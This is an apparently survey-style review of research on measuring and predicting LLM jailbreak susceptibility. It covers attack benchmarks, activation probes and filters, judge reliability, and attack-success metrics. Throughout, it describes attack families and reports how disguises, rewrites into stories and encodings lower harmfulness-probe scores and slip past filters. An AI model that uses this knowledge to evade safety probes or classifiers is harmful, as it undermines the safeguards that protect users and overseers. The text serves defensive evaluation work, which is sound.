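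The prompts also worked on most of the unseen models. In a wider test on 13 of them, including newer, larger and specialised ones, ten had higher attack success rates than the development models' average. Zhang and colleagues write that all were above 60%, including OpenAI's o1. But a different table in their paper gives a rate of 7.0% for a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, which is also treated as a held-out model. None of the development models had that defence, so the low rate could mean that the model is robust, or only that prompts tuned on undefended models don't work on it. The fixed set can't distinguish between these explanations because the prompts aren't adapted to the model.

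The benchmark's rankings are stable. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it at a different size, without one of the model families, or with entirely new prompts, the new rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.893 with the original, meaning that about 2.4 of the 45 model pairs changed order. Leaving out a model family during construction also barely changed the results for larger or newer members of that family. But all these rankings come from versions of the same benchmark, so their agreement shows only that the procedure is repeatable. Testing whether the rankings predict attack outcomes would require attacking each unseen model afresh and comparing the results. Zhang and colleagues stress that the benchmark doesn't replace red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to break a particular model.

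### Borrowing results from similar models

An evaluator with a fixed set of attack prompts can also send a new model only a few of them and estimate the results for the rest. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tried this in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* with 79 models and 2,622 prompts, most of them the final turns of longer jailbreak conversations. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

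They compared two sources of information, the success rate on the small sample and the new model's similarity to models that had already taken the full test. To measure similarity, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its content and calculated the distance between two models' answers to the same prompts. A model whose answers resembled those of easily jailbroken models got a high predicted success rate. In each of 200 random splits, they used 50 models for fitting and 29 for testing.

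Similarity helps most when the sample is tiny. With five prompts, adding similarity to the sample reduced the average prediction error by 5.2 percentage points. With 50 prompts, the reduction was only 0.3 points. The combined method with 50 prompts identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an AUPRC of 0.94, where random flagging would score about 0.25. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows what share of the flagged models are vulnerable as the evaluator flags more of them. The sample alone did almost as well at that size, so a team that can run 50 attack prompts has little need for the similarity calculation.

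Helm and colleagues also measured similarity using only harmless prompts, and these predicted jailbreak success about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. This supports the idea behind attack-agnostic scores, since ordinary answers seem to carry information about a model's resistance to attack. But the method can use that information only because other models have already been tested against the full set of attacks, whereas GREAT Score and its successors try to use no attack results.

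The prediction task is also relatively easy, because the method estimates the success rate on the full set of 2,622 prompts from a small sample of those same prompts. Neither the sample nor the full test includes an attacker who adapts to the model, so a low average error doesn't show that the method could predict the result of a determined attack. The random splits also allow close relatives of a test model to appear among the models used for fitting.

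*N-GLARE* (2025) uses a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Qwen3-4B variants with better safety training showed a clearer internal separation between harmless prompts and jailbreaks. The method needs access to the model's weights, and it also needs jailbreak prompts, so it isn't attack-agnostic either.

Helm and colleagues repeated their analysis on 100 copies of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives to a model. Attack success rates ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. With 50 prompts, the AUPRC for finding the most vulnerable quarter was 0.86, lower than for different models but still far above chance. Two companies could therefore deploy the same model, with the same MMLU-Pro score, and have very different jailbreak rates. Any predictor that assigns one number to a model would miss that difference, so a team has to run even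 a quick test on the exact configuration it plans to release.

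## Predicting which prompts succeed against one model

A team that has settled on one model and configuration may want to know which incoming prompts will jailbreak it. The model-level proxies can't predict this, because they give each model a single number. The team can instead compute an internal safety score for each prompt before the model starts answering.

### Scores read from internal activity

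As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes some of these activations as input. To build one, a team runs labelled prompts through the model, saves the activations, and trains the probe to predict the labels. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that its best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as prompted language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes need access to the model's internals, however.

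The label is usually harmful intent, so the probe learns to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. A team can collect these labels without running any jailbreaks, which makes the score attack-agnostic. But harmful intent depends only on the prompt, while jailbreak success also depends on the target model, the generation settings, and the judge.

A score can detect harmful intent perfectly and still fail to predict which jailbreaks succeed. Suppose two benign prompts score 0.1 and 0.2, two successful jailbreaks score 0.4 and 0.5, and two failed ones score 0.8 and 0.9. Every harmful prompt scores above every benign one, so the AUROC for harmful intent is 1. But the AUROC for success is 0, because both successful jailbreaks score below the failed ones.

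Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, separate three claims that people might make for a score:

- Construct validity means that the score ranks prompts by the property it was trained on, such as harmful above benign.
- Outcome validity means that it ranks prompts by whether they succeed, against a named target model and according to a named judge.
- Decision validity means that a threshold keeps working as intended. A filter set to block 5% of benign prompts should still block about 5% when the prompts change.

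Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

### Testing intent and success on the same prompts

Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 benign goals from JailbreakBench and wrote each in a plain and a disguised form, making 400 prompts. The five disguises were fixed templates, such as role-play or a claim of authority. They were spread evenly over the harmful and benign goals, so a score couldn't separate the two classes just by detecting a template. Llama-3.1-8B answered the harmful prompts, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the answers.

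Luo and colleagues compute their score by inserting three learned vectors into the part of the input that holds the developer's instructions. They measure how strongly 20 of the model's attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) connect the end of the prompt to those vectors. A set of decision trees turns these measurements into a score from 0 to 1. The vectors stay in the same place whatever the user writes, so disguising a request can't change the score merely by moving the words the score depends on. They left the vectors out when they generated the answers.

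They trained the score on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, half of them harmful. On other BeaverTails prompts it had an AUROC of 0.985 for harmful intent. On the JailbreakBench goals they found:

| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 5 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| AUROC for harmful intent | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for success, among harmful requests | 0.128 | 0.220 |

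The disguises made the requests more dangerous, yet the requests scored as safer. Based on the effects Luo and colleagues report, disguises lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of benign ones by about 0.03.

Among the disguised requests, 27 succeeded and 73 failed. Pairing each success with each failure gives 1,971 pairs, and the success had the higher score in only about 22% of them (95% interval for the AUROC, 0.109 to 0.343). The plain requests show the same reversal, though with only five successes, so the disguises didn't create it.

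Flipping the score would give an AUROC of 0.780 for predicting success among the disguised harmful requests, but a filter using the flipped score would block benign prompts first, because they tend to have the lowest original scores.

### Why successful jailbreaks score low

Selection could explain much of this. If a model refuses requests that its internal activity represents as harmful, the ones it answers will tend to be those represented as less harmful, and a score computed from the same activity will rank them low.

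Some of the goals may also be milder than others, and a mild request would get a low score and a helpful answer whether plain or disguised. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend choosing base requests for which any compliant answer would count as harmful, and a list with borderline requests wouldn't meet that standard. Luo and colleagues' data give this explanation some support. When they ranked the newly successful requests by how far the disguise changed each score, the AUROC was 0.421, much closer to chance, so the level of the score matters more than the drop. But a lower disguised score still went with a higher chance of success after they controlled for the plain request's score, so mildness probably isn't the whole explanation.

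*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) found something similar in older models (Vicuna, Qwen1.5 and MPT). Effective jailbreaks lowered an internal measure of harmfulness in most of the models, but the size of the drop was not clearly related to how often a jailbreak worked.

*HARC* (2026) describes harmfulness and refusal as separate directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that diverge most in the late layers. An input could then suppress refusal without hiding the harm, and the model could comply with a request it represents as harmful. But if harmfulness and refusal were completely unrelated, a harmfulness score would have an AUROC near 0.5 for predicting jailbreak success. A value of 0.220 suggests that they are related.

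In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) found that attacks suppress some internal signals of harm, but others stay active even when a jailbreak succeeds. This is compatible with Luo and colleagues' result because Yin and colleagues' detector compares harmful prompts with benign ones. A successful jailbreak can look more harmful than a benign prompt but less harmful than a failed jailbreak, as in the six-prompt example.

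### What a filter would block

Luo and colleagues then used the score as a filter. They chose thresholds using only benign BeaverTails prompts and applied them to the 100 disguised harmful requests. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Filter setting | Benign prompts blocked | Failed attacks blocked | Successful attacks blocked | Share of admitted requests that succeed |
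|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0 of 73 | 0 of 27 | 27.0% |
| 5% false alarms | 5.7% | 31 of 73 (42.5%) | 4 of 27 (14.8%) | 35.4% |
| 10% false alarms | 11.1% | 59 of 73 (80.8%) | 8 of 27 (29.6%) | 57.6% |

At the 5% setting, the filter lets through 23 of the 27 jailbreaks. The four it stops are about 2.6 times as many as random blocking would stop while blocking the same share of benign prompts. But most of the requests it blocks would have failed anyway. The gap between 42.5% and 14.8% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 9 to 45 percentage points.

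The last column makes the filter look worse than it is. The success rate among admitted requests rises because the filter removes so many failures, even though the number of successful jailbreaks falls. The sample also contains only harmful requests. When Luo and colleagues added an equal number of disguised benign prompts, the success rate among admitted prompts at the 5% setting was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with random blocking, compared with 8.4 points without them.

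At the 5% setting, Luo and colleagues attribute 53% of the missed jailbreaks to requests that the filter would have missed even without a disguise, 23% to the general drop in scores, and only 24% to the reversal. At the 10% setting, the reversal accounts for 53% of the misses.

### Other models, attacks and judges

With only 27 successes, a few unusual requests could strongly affect the result. Three of the five disguises produced two successes each, and the other two produced the remaining 21. Part of the reversal comes from differences between disguises, because the more successful disguises tended to have lower scores. After Luo and colleagues removed those differences, the AUROC for success rose to 0.333 (interval 0.236 to 0.444), which is still below chance. The result hardly changed when they generated each answer five more times with random sampling.

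They also repeated the test on two other models, training a separate score for each:

| Target model | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, disguised | AUROC for success (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 27% | 0.220 (0.109 to 0.343) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 10% | 0.078 (0.027 to 0.139) |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 68% | 70% | 0.470 (0.345 to 0.598) |

The reversal is stronger for Qwen, but this is based on only ten successes. For Mistral, the score is not clearly related to success. This fits the selection explanation, because Mistral answers most harmful requests even when they are plain, so a request doesn't need to look harmless to succeed.

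The other checks used seven published attack methods against Llama. The success rates in the table are from Llama Guard, and the last two columns give the AUROC for predicting success when Llama Guard or Qwen3-14B labels the answers.

| Attack | Requests | Success rate, plain to attacked | AUROC, Llama Guard | AUROC, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 100 | 5% to 34% | 0.195 (0.110 to 0.291) | 0.237 (0.131 to 0.360) |
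| GCG | 100 | 11% to 17% | 0.189 (0.085 to 0.315) | 0.264 (0.089 to 0.476) |
| TAP | 50 | 2% to 16% | 0.310 (0.140 to 0.500) | 0.206 (0.043 to 0.426) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 50 | 2% to 38% | 0.284 (0.143 to 0.447) | 0.515 (0.262 to 0.767) |
| Best-of-N | 200 | 10% to 94% | 0.345 (0.167 to 0.541) | 0.536 (0.444 to 0.626) |
| PAIR | 100 | 5% to 52% | 0.485 (0.371 to 0.599) | 0.425 (0.237 to 0.624) |
| Many-shot | 200 | 10% to 18% | 0.478 (0.380 to 0.576) | 0.494 (0.395 to 0.591) |

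The reversal is clear under both judges only for AutoDAN and GCG. For PAIR, Best-of-N and many-shot attacks, the results are compatible with no relationship. Luo and colleagues write in their abstract that the reversal persists across three models and seven attack families, which is a stronger claim than these intervals support. No interval lies entirely above 0.5, so the score never clearly picked out successful jailbreaks. The tests also overlap heavily, since they share one pool of 200 goals. Luo and colleagues estimate that all their model and attack comparisons together carry about as much information as 2.5 independent ones.

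Changing the judge barely affected the main result. With Qwen3 as the judge, only 14 of the 27 successes on Llama still counted, but the AUROC stayed at 0.220.

The reversal doesn't depend on the inserted vectors either. Four other internal scores, three of which insert nothing into the prompt, had AUROCs for success between 0.145 and 0.248. Llama Guard, applied to the prompts instead of the answers, got 0.507. On 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection with more natural wording, the main score got 0.359 and Llama Guard 0.625. Llama Guard also classified the answers, so errors common to both uses may have raised its 0.625.

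### Training on success labels

The activations do contain information about success. Luo and colleagues trained a new readout on the same internal measurements, using labels for whether each jailbreak had worked. They tested it only on goals left out of training, and its AUROC for predicting success on the disguised harmful requests was 0.930.

Some of the readout's performance comes from learning which disguises work. A predictor using only each disguise's success rate would get an AUROC of about 0.77. When Luo and colleagues held out one family of disguises at a time, the readout still had an AUROC of 0.875 on disguises it hadn't seen. With Qwen3's labels, the main figure fell from 0.930 to 0.883, and there were too few successes to tell whether the readout had learned anything beyond each disguise's success rate.

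On WildJailbreak, the readout scored 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a simple model that used only the words of the prompt. The interval for the difference runs from 0.016 to 0.139, so the activations may add very little there. The readout also seems to have been trained on some WildJailbreak prompts and tested on others. If so, the result doesn't show that a readout trained on the five templates would work on more natural jailbreaks.

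If a filter used the success-trained readout to block as many disguised requests as the 5% filter, about 6% of the requests it admitted would succeed, compared with 35% for the 5% filter. This comparison covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many benign prompts the new filter would block. The readout also isn't attack-agnostic, because a team has to run jailbreaks to get the labels for training it.

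### Attack methods the probe hasn't seen

A much larger study gives reason to doubt that probes trained to predict jailbreak success work on new kinds of attack. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They tested these attempts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained probes to predict success from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

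For attack methods in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% of the time on Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, because Kirch and colleagues used equal numbers of successes and failures.

They then took the ten most successful methods and held out one at a time. Average accuracy on the held-out methods ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe. Ministral, which had no safety training, had the best results (74% to 79%). On the other four models, no type of probe averaged above 64%, and accuracy on individual methods often fell below 50%.

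The probes may have ranked the prompts well despite their low accuracy. Kirch and colleagues seem to have tested each held-out method on all 300 requests, without balancing successes and failures. On Llama 3.2 3B, even the best method worked only 14% of the time, so predicting failure every time would have been at least 86% accurate. A probe trained on balanced data could rank those prompts correctly and still misclassify most of them, because its threshold is set for data in which half the prompts succeed. AUROC would distinguish a bad ranking from a badly placed threshold, though either would be a serious problem for a filter.

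The difference from Luo and colleagues' 0.875 is probably due to how different the held-out attacks were. Luo and colleagues' five disguises all wrap a request in a short template. Kirch and colleagues used methods ranging from long series of examples to altered spelling, and concluded that different methods exploit different features of the prompt. They also found evidence that the features have a causal effect. Shifting the activations in the direction that one type of probe associated with success raised the average rate of harmful compliance from 21% to 41%, and shifting them the other way lowered it to about 5%.

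### When a harmfulness score stops measuring harm

Probes can also lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what they are meant to measure. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. The probes separated malicious from benign prompts with about 99% accuracy when the test and training prompts came from the same datasets, but they detected only between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other datasets.

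The probes seem to have learned the form of the requests. Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless and kept the grammar, and the probes still classified 63% to 92% of these requests as malicious. The probes usually classified the same requests correctly after they were reworded. A simple word-counting classifier did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, which also suggests those datasets are a weak test of whether a score detects harm.

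Luo and colleagues show how a badly designed test can hide this problem. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, for example in base64, their score had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.89. But a measure of character variety that uses no language model separated the harmful prompts from the benign ones almost perfectly. When they encoded the benign prompts as well, the score's AUROC fell to about 0.5. Tests on encoded prompts therefore need benign prompts encoded the same way.

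A threshold can fail on new data even if the score still ranks prompts well. On WildJailbreak, Luo and colleagues' score had an AUROC of 0.850 for harmful intent. But a threshold set for 1% false alarms on BeaverTails caught only 3% of the harmful prompts, while one chosen for WildJailbreak would have caught 25%. On the disguised JailbreakBench requests, the BeaverTails threshold blocked none.

### Probes in production

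Companies need very low false-alarm rates, since nearly all of their traffic is benign. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes Google uses with Gemini, tested a probe that blocked 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. It missed 8.6% of plain requests for help with cyberattacks and 42.5% of similar requests that another model had rewritten as stories. When they put more weight on avoiding false alarms, the probe blocked only 0.2% of the coding prompts but missed about 70% of the rewritten requests.

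They also had a model check that the answers to the rewritten requests were harmful, comparing them with what Gemini would write without safety training. This keeps rewrites that have lost their harmful meaning from counting as misses. The Retention Score's paraphrases had no such check. The results fit the idea that a harmfulness probe is weakest on the prompts that succeed, but they don't include a matching set of rewritten requests that failed, so they can't show whether the probe ranks successes below failures.

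A defender can avoid much of the prediction problem by checking the answer as well as the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a probe monitors the whole exchange while the model is writing and sends suspicious cases to a stronger classifier. The training labels describe how harmful the exchange is, which is much closer to jailbreak success than the intent behind a prompt. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a single jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. The system can stop a harmful answer partway through, but it can't give a score before the model starts to answer.

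## How reliable the attack success rate itself is

The attack success rate, which the comparisons so far have treated as the correct answer, is itself a measurement that depends on the judge, the requests, the number of tries, the sampling settings and how the attacker configures the attack. Noise in the rate can make a good score look like a poor predictor. A useless score can also appear to predict the rate if both contain the same errors.

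### One set of answers, several success rates

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on the same 596 answers. One judge was a classifier trained for the HarmBench benchmark, and the others were small chat models prompted to decide whether an answer complied with the harmful request. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people also called harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

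| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate on these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier flags too many answers as harmful, while the chat models miss too many harmful answers and are also easy to mislead. When Gao put one sentence of refusal in front of harmful answers, the chat models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, compared with 0.4% for the classifier. If a chat model is the judge, a target model that apologises and then complies would therefore look much safer than it is.

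These results probably make the classifier look better than it is, since the answers come from the set that HarmBench's designers built to validate it. Gao also didn't tune the chat models' instructions, and tested no large commercial model. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that GPT-4 agreed with human labels on 92% of 100 answers, compared with 62% for a check that looks only for refusal phrases. So some chat models can judge well on at least some data.

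A judge's overall agreement with a stronger model is a poor guide to how accurately it measures jailbreak success. According to *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with a frontier model on nearly four fifths of answers but under-reported jailbreak success more than twentyfold. This can happen when most answers are refusals, because a judge can label the refusals correctly and still miss nearly all the successful jailbreaks.

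In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing judging methods on 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, after removing the obvious refusals. Their human labels counted an attack as successful only if the answer to the harmful question was complete, and 22% of the attacks met that standard. One method flagged none of the answers as successful attacks, and another flagged about 92%. Because most of the attacks had failed, the method that flagged none matched the human labels 78% of the time, more often than four of the other seven methods.

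Judges can disagree about which answers are harmful, as well as how many. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used two judges on the same 12 million answers from Qwen2.5-3B. The attack success rate was 4.4% with one judge and 0.3% with the other, the HarmBench classifier. Only 0.12% of the answers were flagged by both judges, less than half of those the HarmBench classifier flagged, so changing the more lenient judge's threshold wouldn't necessarily make the two agree.

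### How judge errors distort a comparison

If the true success rate is $\alpha$, a judge with true-positive rate $\text{TPR}$ (the same as recall) and false-positive rate $\text{FPR}$ gives, on average,

$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable models can appear different. Both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the safe ones, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones, so the measured rate is 60%. Equal judge accuracy across models therefore doesn't make their measured success rates comparable.

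Such differences between models seem to be common. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), agreement between the judge and human reviewers fell steeply as the measured success rate rose, with a correlation of -0.96 across 12 models. Each agreement figure rests on only about 80 answers, and the most vulnerable models were also small and often wrote incoherent text. But the pattern is too strong to treat judge errors as random noise.

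Gao suggests correcting a classifier's success rate by multiplying it by its precision. That works on Gao's own data, where it turns 53% into 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. It would fail for a well-defended model, because precision depends on how many of the answers are harmful. Suppose only 5% are, and the classifier has the same error rates as before (a false-positive rate of about 16%). It would report about 20%. Multiplying by 0.835 gives 17%, still more than three times the true rate. Solving the formula above for $\alpha$ gives the right answer:

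$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

This requires error rates measured on answers like the ones being judged, because they can vary a lot. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels and found that four judges averaged only slightly better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The HarmBench classifier, which was 90% accurate in Gao's test, was right on as few as 45% of one model's answers to plain requests. However, people labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the easy refusals. The result therefore shows that judges are bad at sorting doubtful cases, and they may do better across everything a model writes.

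### Attack rankings and model rankings

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench. They judged success in three ways: by the absence of listed refusal phrases, with a trained classifier, and with Qwen3-30B following a rubric that covers refusal, specific detail and convincingness. The table gives averages over the three target models, some calculated from the published results.

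| Attack | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first by two of the methods and last by the third. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final answers to translated requests and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but doesn't help an attacker.

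The ranking of target models was more stable than the ranking of attacks. Averaged over all eight attacks, Vicuna was the most vulnerable and Llama 2 the least by all three methods. This is encouraging for validating scores that rank models, although three models is a very small sample. The rates themselves differed greatly between methods, with Llama 2's average ranging from 10% to 45%. For PAIR alone, the order of the models depended on the judge. Llama 2 was the most vulnerable of the three according to the classifier, at 60%, but the least according to Qwen3-30B, at 8%.

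Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment once and didn't check Qwen3-30B's judgments against independent human labels. They also used Qwen3-30B to write the persuasive prompts and to guide PAIR. Qwen3-30B gave persuasion a high success rate, but the classifier found almost no successes, so the high rate could partly reflect a bias toward answers to prompts Qwen3-30B had written.

### Requests that aren't harmful

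An attack success rate is hard to interpret if answering the requests would do no harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published list of 160 "harmful" requests, on which success rates ranged from 31% to 52% across models without any jailbreak. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were fine. High success rates in that category are weak evidence about safety, and a robustness score that failed to predict them might still be valid.

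The choice of requests affects the attack success rate even when all of them are harmful. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues sent about 12,000 prompts to 12 models and kept the prompts that got an unsafe answer from at least two models. They ranked these prompts by how many models had answered safely, and reviewers chose 24 from the top 75 in each hazard category. This is a sensible way to find requests where a jailbreak could make a difference, but the resulting rates don't estimate how often models fail on harmful requests in general.

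### The number of tries and the sampling settings

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first attack sampled 392 answers to each request, eight from each of 49 sampling settings, and an automatic scorer picked the most promising one, while the second attack sampled only one answer. If every answer had a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time.

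The effect of temperature on the attack success rate depends on the number of tries. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 chat models, the success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% across most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature. This is because a higher temperature spreads the successful answers over more requests. Suppose a fifth of the requests always succeed at one setting and the rest never do, while at another setting every request succeeds a fifth of the time. A single try gives a 20% success rate at both settings, but 49 tries give 20% at the first and nearly 100% at the second.

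Nguyen and colleagues found the same effect without using an attack. Llama 2 gave no successful answers when they sent it each of the 50 requests once. When they sent each request 100 times at a common default temperature, Qwen3-30B judged at least one answer successful for half of the requests. The figure was about 42% in an informal check by hand and 100% with the refusal-phrase check.

More tries also give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If the judge's false-positive rate is 1%, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 independent tries. Schwinn and colleagues found that such errors affect the results for Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. In one of their comparisons, it had the highest success rate of the attacks they tested, but the lowest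 after they corrected for the judge's precision.

### The configuration of the attack

An attack's success rate depends on how the evaluator runs it, which the attack's name doesn't specify. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first compared one answer per request for the nested-fiction attack with up to 25 for an attack that rewords the request. The rewording attack had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When they allowed both attacks at most five answers per request, nested fiction led 66% to 16%. The second comparison isn't entirely fair either, because they also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one.

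In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) found that even an attack's most successful configuration fails on some requests where its other configurations succeed. A team that fixes only the failures found with the best configuration could remain vulnerable to the other configurations.

### Measuring each model with and without the attack

The MLCommons Resilience Gap compares how often each model gives unsafe answers to plain requests and to jailbroken ones, using the same judge for both. The plain requests provide a baseline for how often the model fails without a jailbreak. The validation of Retention-I had no such baseline.

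The baseline also removes part of the judge's error. If the judge has the same error rates in both conditions, subtracting one rate from the other gives

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{attack}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{plain}} = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,(\alpha_{\text{attack}}-\alpha_{\text{plain}})$$

False alarms no longer add a constant amount, though they still shrink the gap. But the error rates probably differ with and without the attack, because jailbreaks often change the form of the answer. Suppose 7% of answers are harmful in both cases, and unusual formatting raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 13%. The benchmark would then show a gap of about 7 points even though the attack had not increased the share of harmful answers. That is nearly as large as the 7.57-point gap Maple and colleagues found across their eight models.

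Their published error rates can't be used to check this. On 859 hand-labelled answers, the judge missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it had flagged safe answers that often in the benchmark, at least 37.9% of all answers would have been rated unsafe, but the overall rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. The hand-labelled answers came from only 15 requests and were presumably harder to judge. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 and a single reviewer labelled the rest, so the human labels are uncertain too.

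A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. A model that answers most plain requests has little room to get worse, so it can have a small gap and still be the most dangerous model tested. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, well above the overall figure. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, may have been at a disadvantage because Maple and colleagues used it to help choose the attack configurations and to generate the prompts for one attack.

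Plain and attacked requests also need the same number of tries. Maple and colleagues count single answers in both conditions. An evaluator who compared one plain request with the best of 100 attacked ones would credit the jailbreak with successes that repetition alone could produce.

### How much effort an attack takes

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) describes two models that receive the same harmful request. One complies on the first try, the other only on the tenth. With a limit of ten tries, the attack success rate is 100% for both, although the second model takes ten times as many attempts to break.

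They measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. The total includes running the target model and the judge, any model that rewrites the prompts, and any gradient calculations. Plotting the share of requests broken against the average computation spent gives a risk-compute curve, and one summary of it is the computation needed to break half of the requests. These are results for Qwen2.5 models on HarmBench, in trillions of operations:

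| Model size | Template attack: success in 10 steps | Template attack: computation to reach 50% | Gradient attack: success in 10 steps | Gradient attack: computation to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 98% | 13.4 | 81% | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |

The template attack's success rate is nearly the same for all three models, while the computation it needs nearly triples. A validation study could therefore rank models that all eventually fail by the computation an attack needs. But most of the gradient attack's twentyfold increase probably comes from running a model about 15 times as large, not from better resistance at each step. Someone attacking a commercial model through its interface pays per query and not directly for that computation.

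*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates how many dollars an attacker would expect to spend before finding a reusable jailbreak, meaning one that works on at least a set share of the requests in a field such as chemistry. This measure is closer to what matters to someone attacking a commercial system, but it depends on current prices and on which jailbreaks the attacker tries.

The effort needed to break a model can also depend on the attack, which a single number would not show. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that extra safety training reduced PAIR's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 98% to 75% but raised the gradient attack's from 36% to 67%. Their judge was an 8-billion-parameter chat model. When a judge wrongly marks an attack as successful, the attack ends early and the model looks easier to break than it is.

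More tries may add less on recent frontier models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that about half of the successes of one iterative attack on Fable 5 came at its first step. If that holds for other attacks, a one-step success rate would capture about half of the successes that the full attack finds.

### Random error makes a correlation smaller

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation between models that isn't random error. If the errors in two measures are independent, the correlation one observes is

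$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{score}}\times\text{reliability}_{\text{outcome}}}$$

If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.8 for the score and 0.7 for the attack success rate, the expected observed correlation is $0.9\times\sqrt{0.56}$, or about 0.67. A correlation that low could easily lead a researcher to dismiss a good score. Even a perfect score, measured without error, would correlate with this attack success rate at only about 0.84 on average. The formula is for Pearson correlations, but random error usually weakens rank correlations in a similar way.

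A reliability of 0.7 is realistic for a small test. Suppose models' true success rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the evaluator tries one attack on each of 50 randomly chosen requests per model. Chance adds a standard error of about 6 points, which gives a reliability of about 0.7. With 300 requests per model, reliability rises to about 0.94. An evaluator can estimate reliability by repeating the whole test with new requests and checking how well the results agree.

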